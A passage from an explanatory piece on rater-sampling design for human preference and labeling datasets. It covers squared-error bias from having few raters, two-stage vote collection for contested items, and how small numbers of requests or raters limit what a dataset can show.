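Adding pairs gives a better picture of the range of questions users ask, but it doesn't correct the distortions in the last two columns, because each new pair has the same small number of votes. A developer with three raters per pair would mistake more than a quarter of the 60–40 pairs for unanimous ones, however many pairs the dataset contained.

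The best choice depends on what the developer wants to know. To compare two models' average performance, it usually makes sense to spread the votes over many items and use squared error. If p is the true share, ŝ the prediction and m the number of raters, then on average

squared error = (p − ŝ)² + p(1 − p)/m

The last term comes from the small number of raters. It is the same for every model, so it doesn't affect how they compare, and the developer can estimate and subtract it if each item has at least two votes. But the developer needs many votes on a particular question to decide whether it is contested or to show users how raters split.

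A two-stage design can serve both purposes. The developer first collects two or three votes on every item, then adds more on items that look contested and on a random sample of the rest. The random sample matters because some contested items will look unanimous after only two or three votes. Zhang and Çöltekin similarly suggest that controversial items need more raters than clear ones.

The number of votes can still exaggerate how much a dataset shows. Jiang and colleagues' 500 pairs come from only 50 requests. If all the pairs for a request gave the same result, the 4-point margin of error would grow to about 13 points. The number of raters matters too. The Arabic dataset has more than 20,000 votes, but each dialect had only three raters, who judged all of its comments. One of the Moroccan raters called 55 percent of comments sexist and another 33 percent. Asking those three about another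 thousand comments would show more about what each of them considers sexist, but little about what other Moroccans do.
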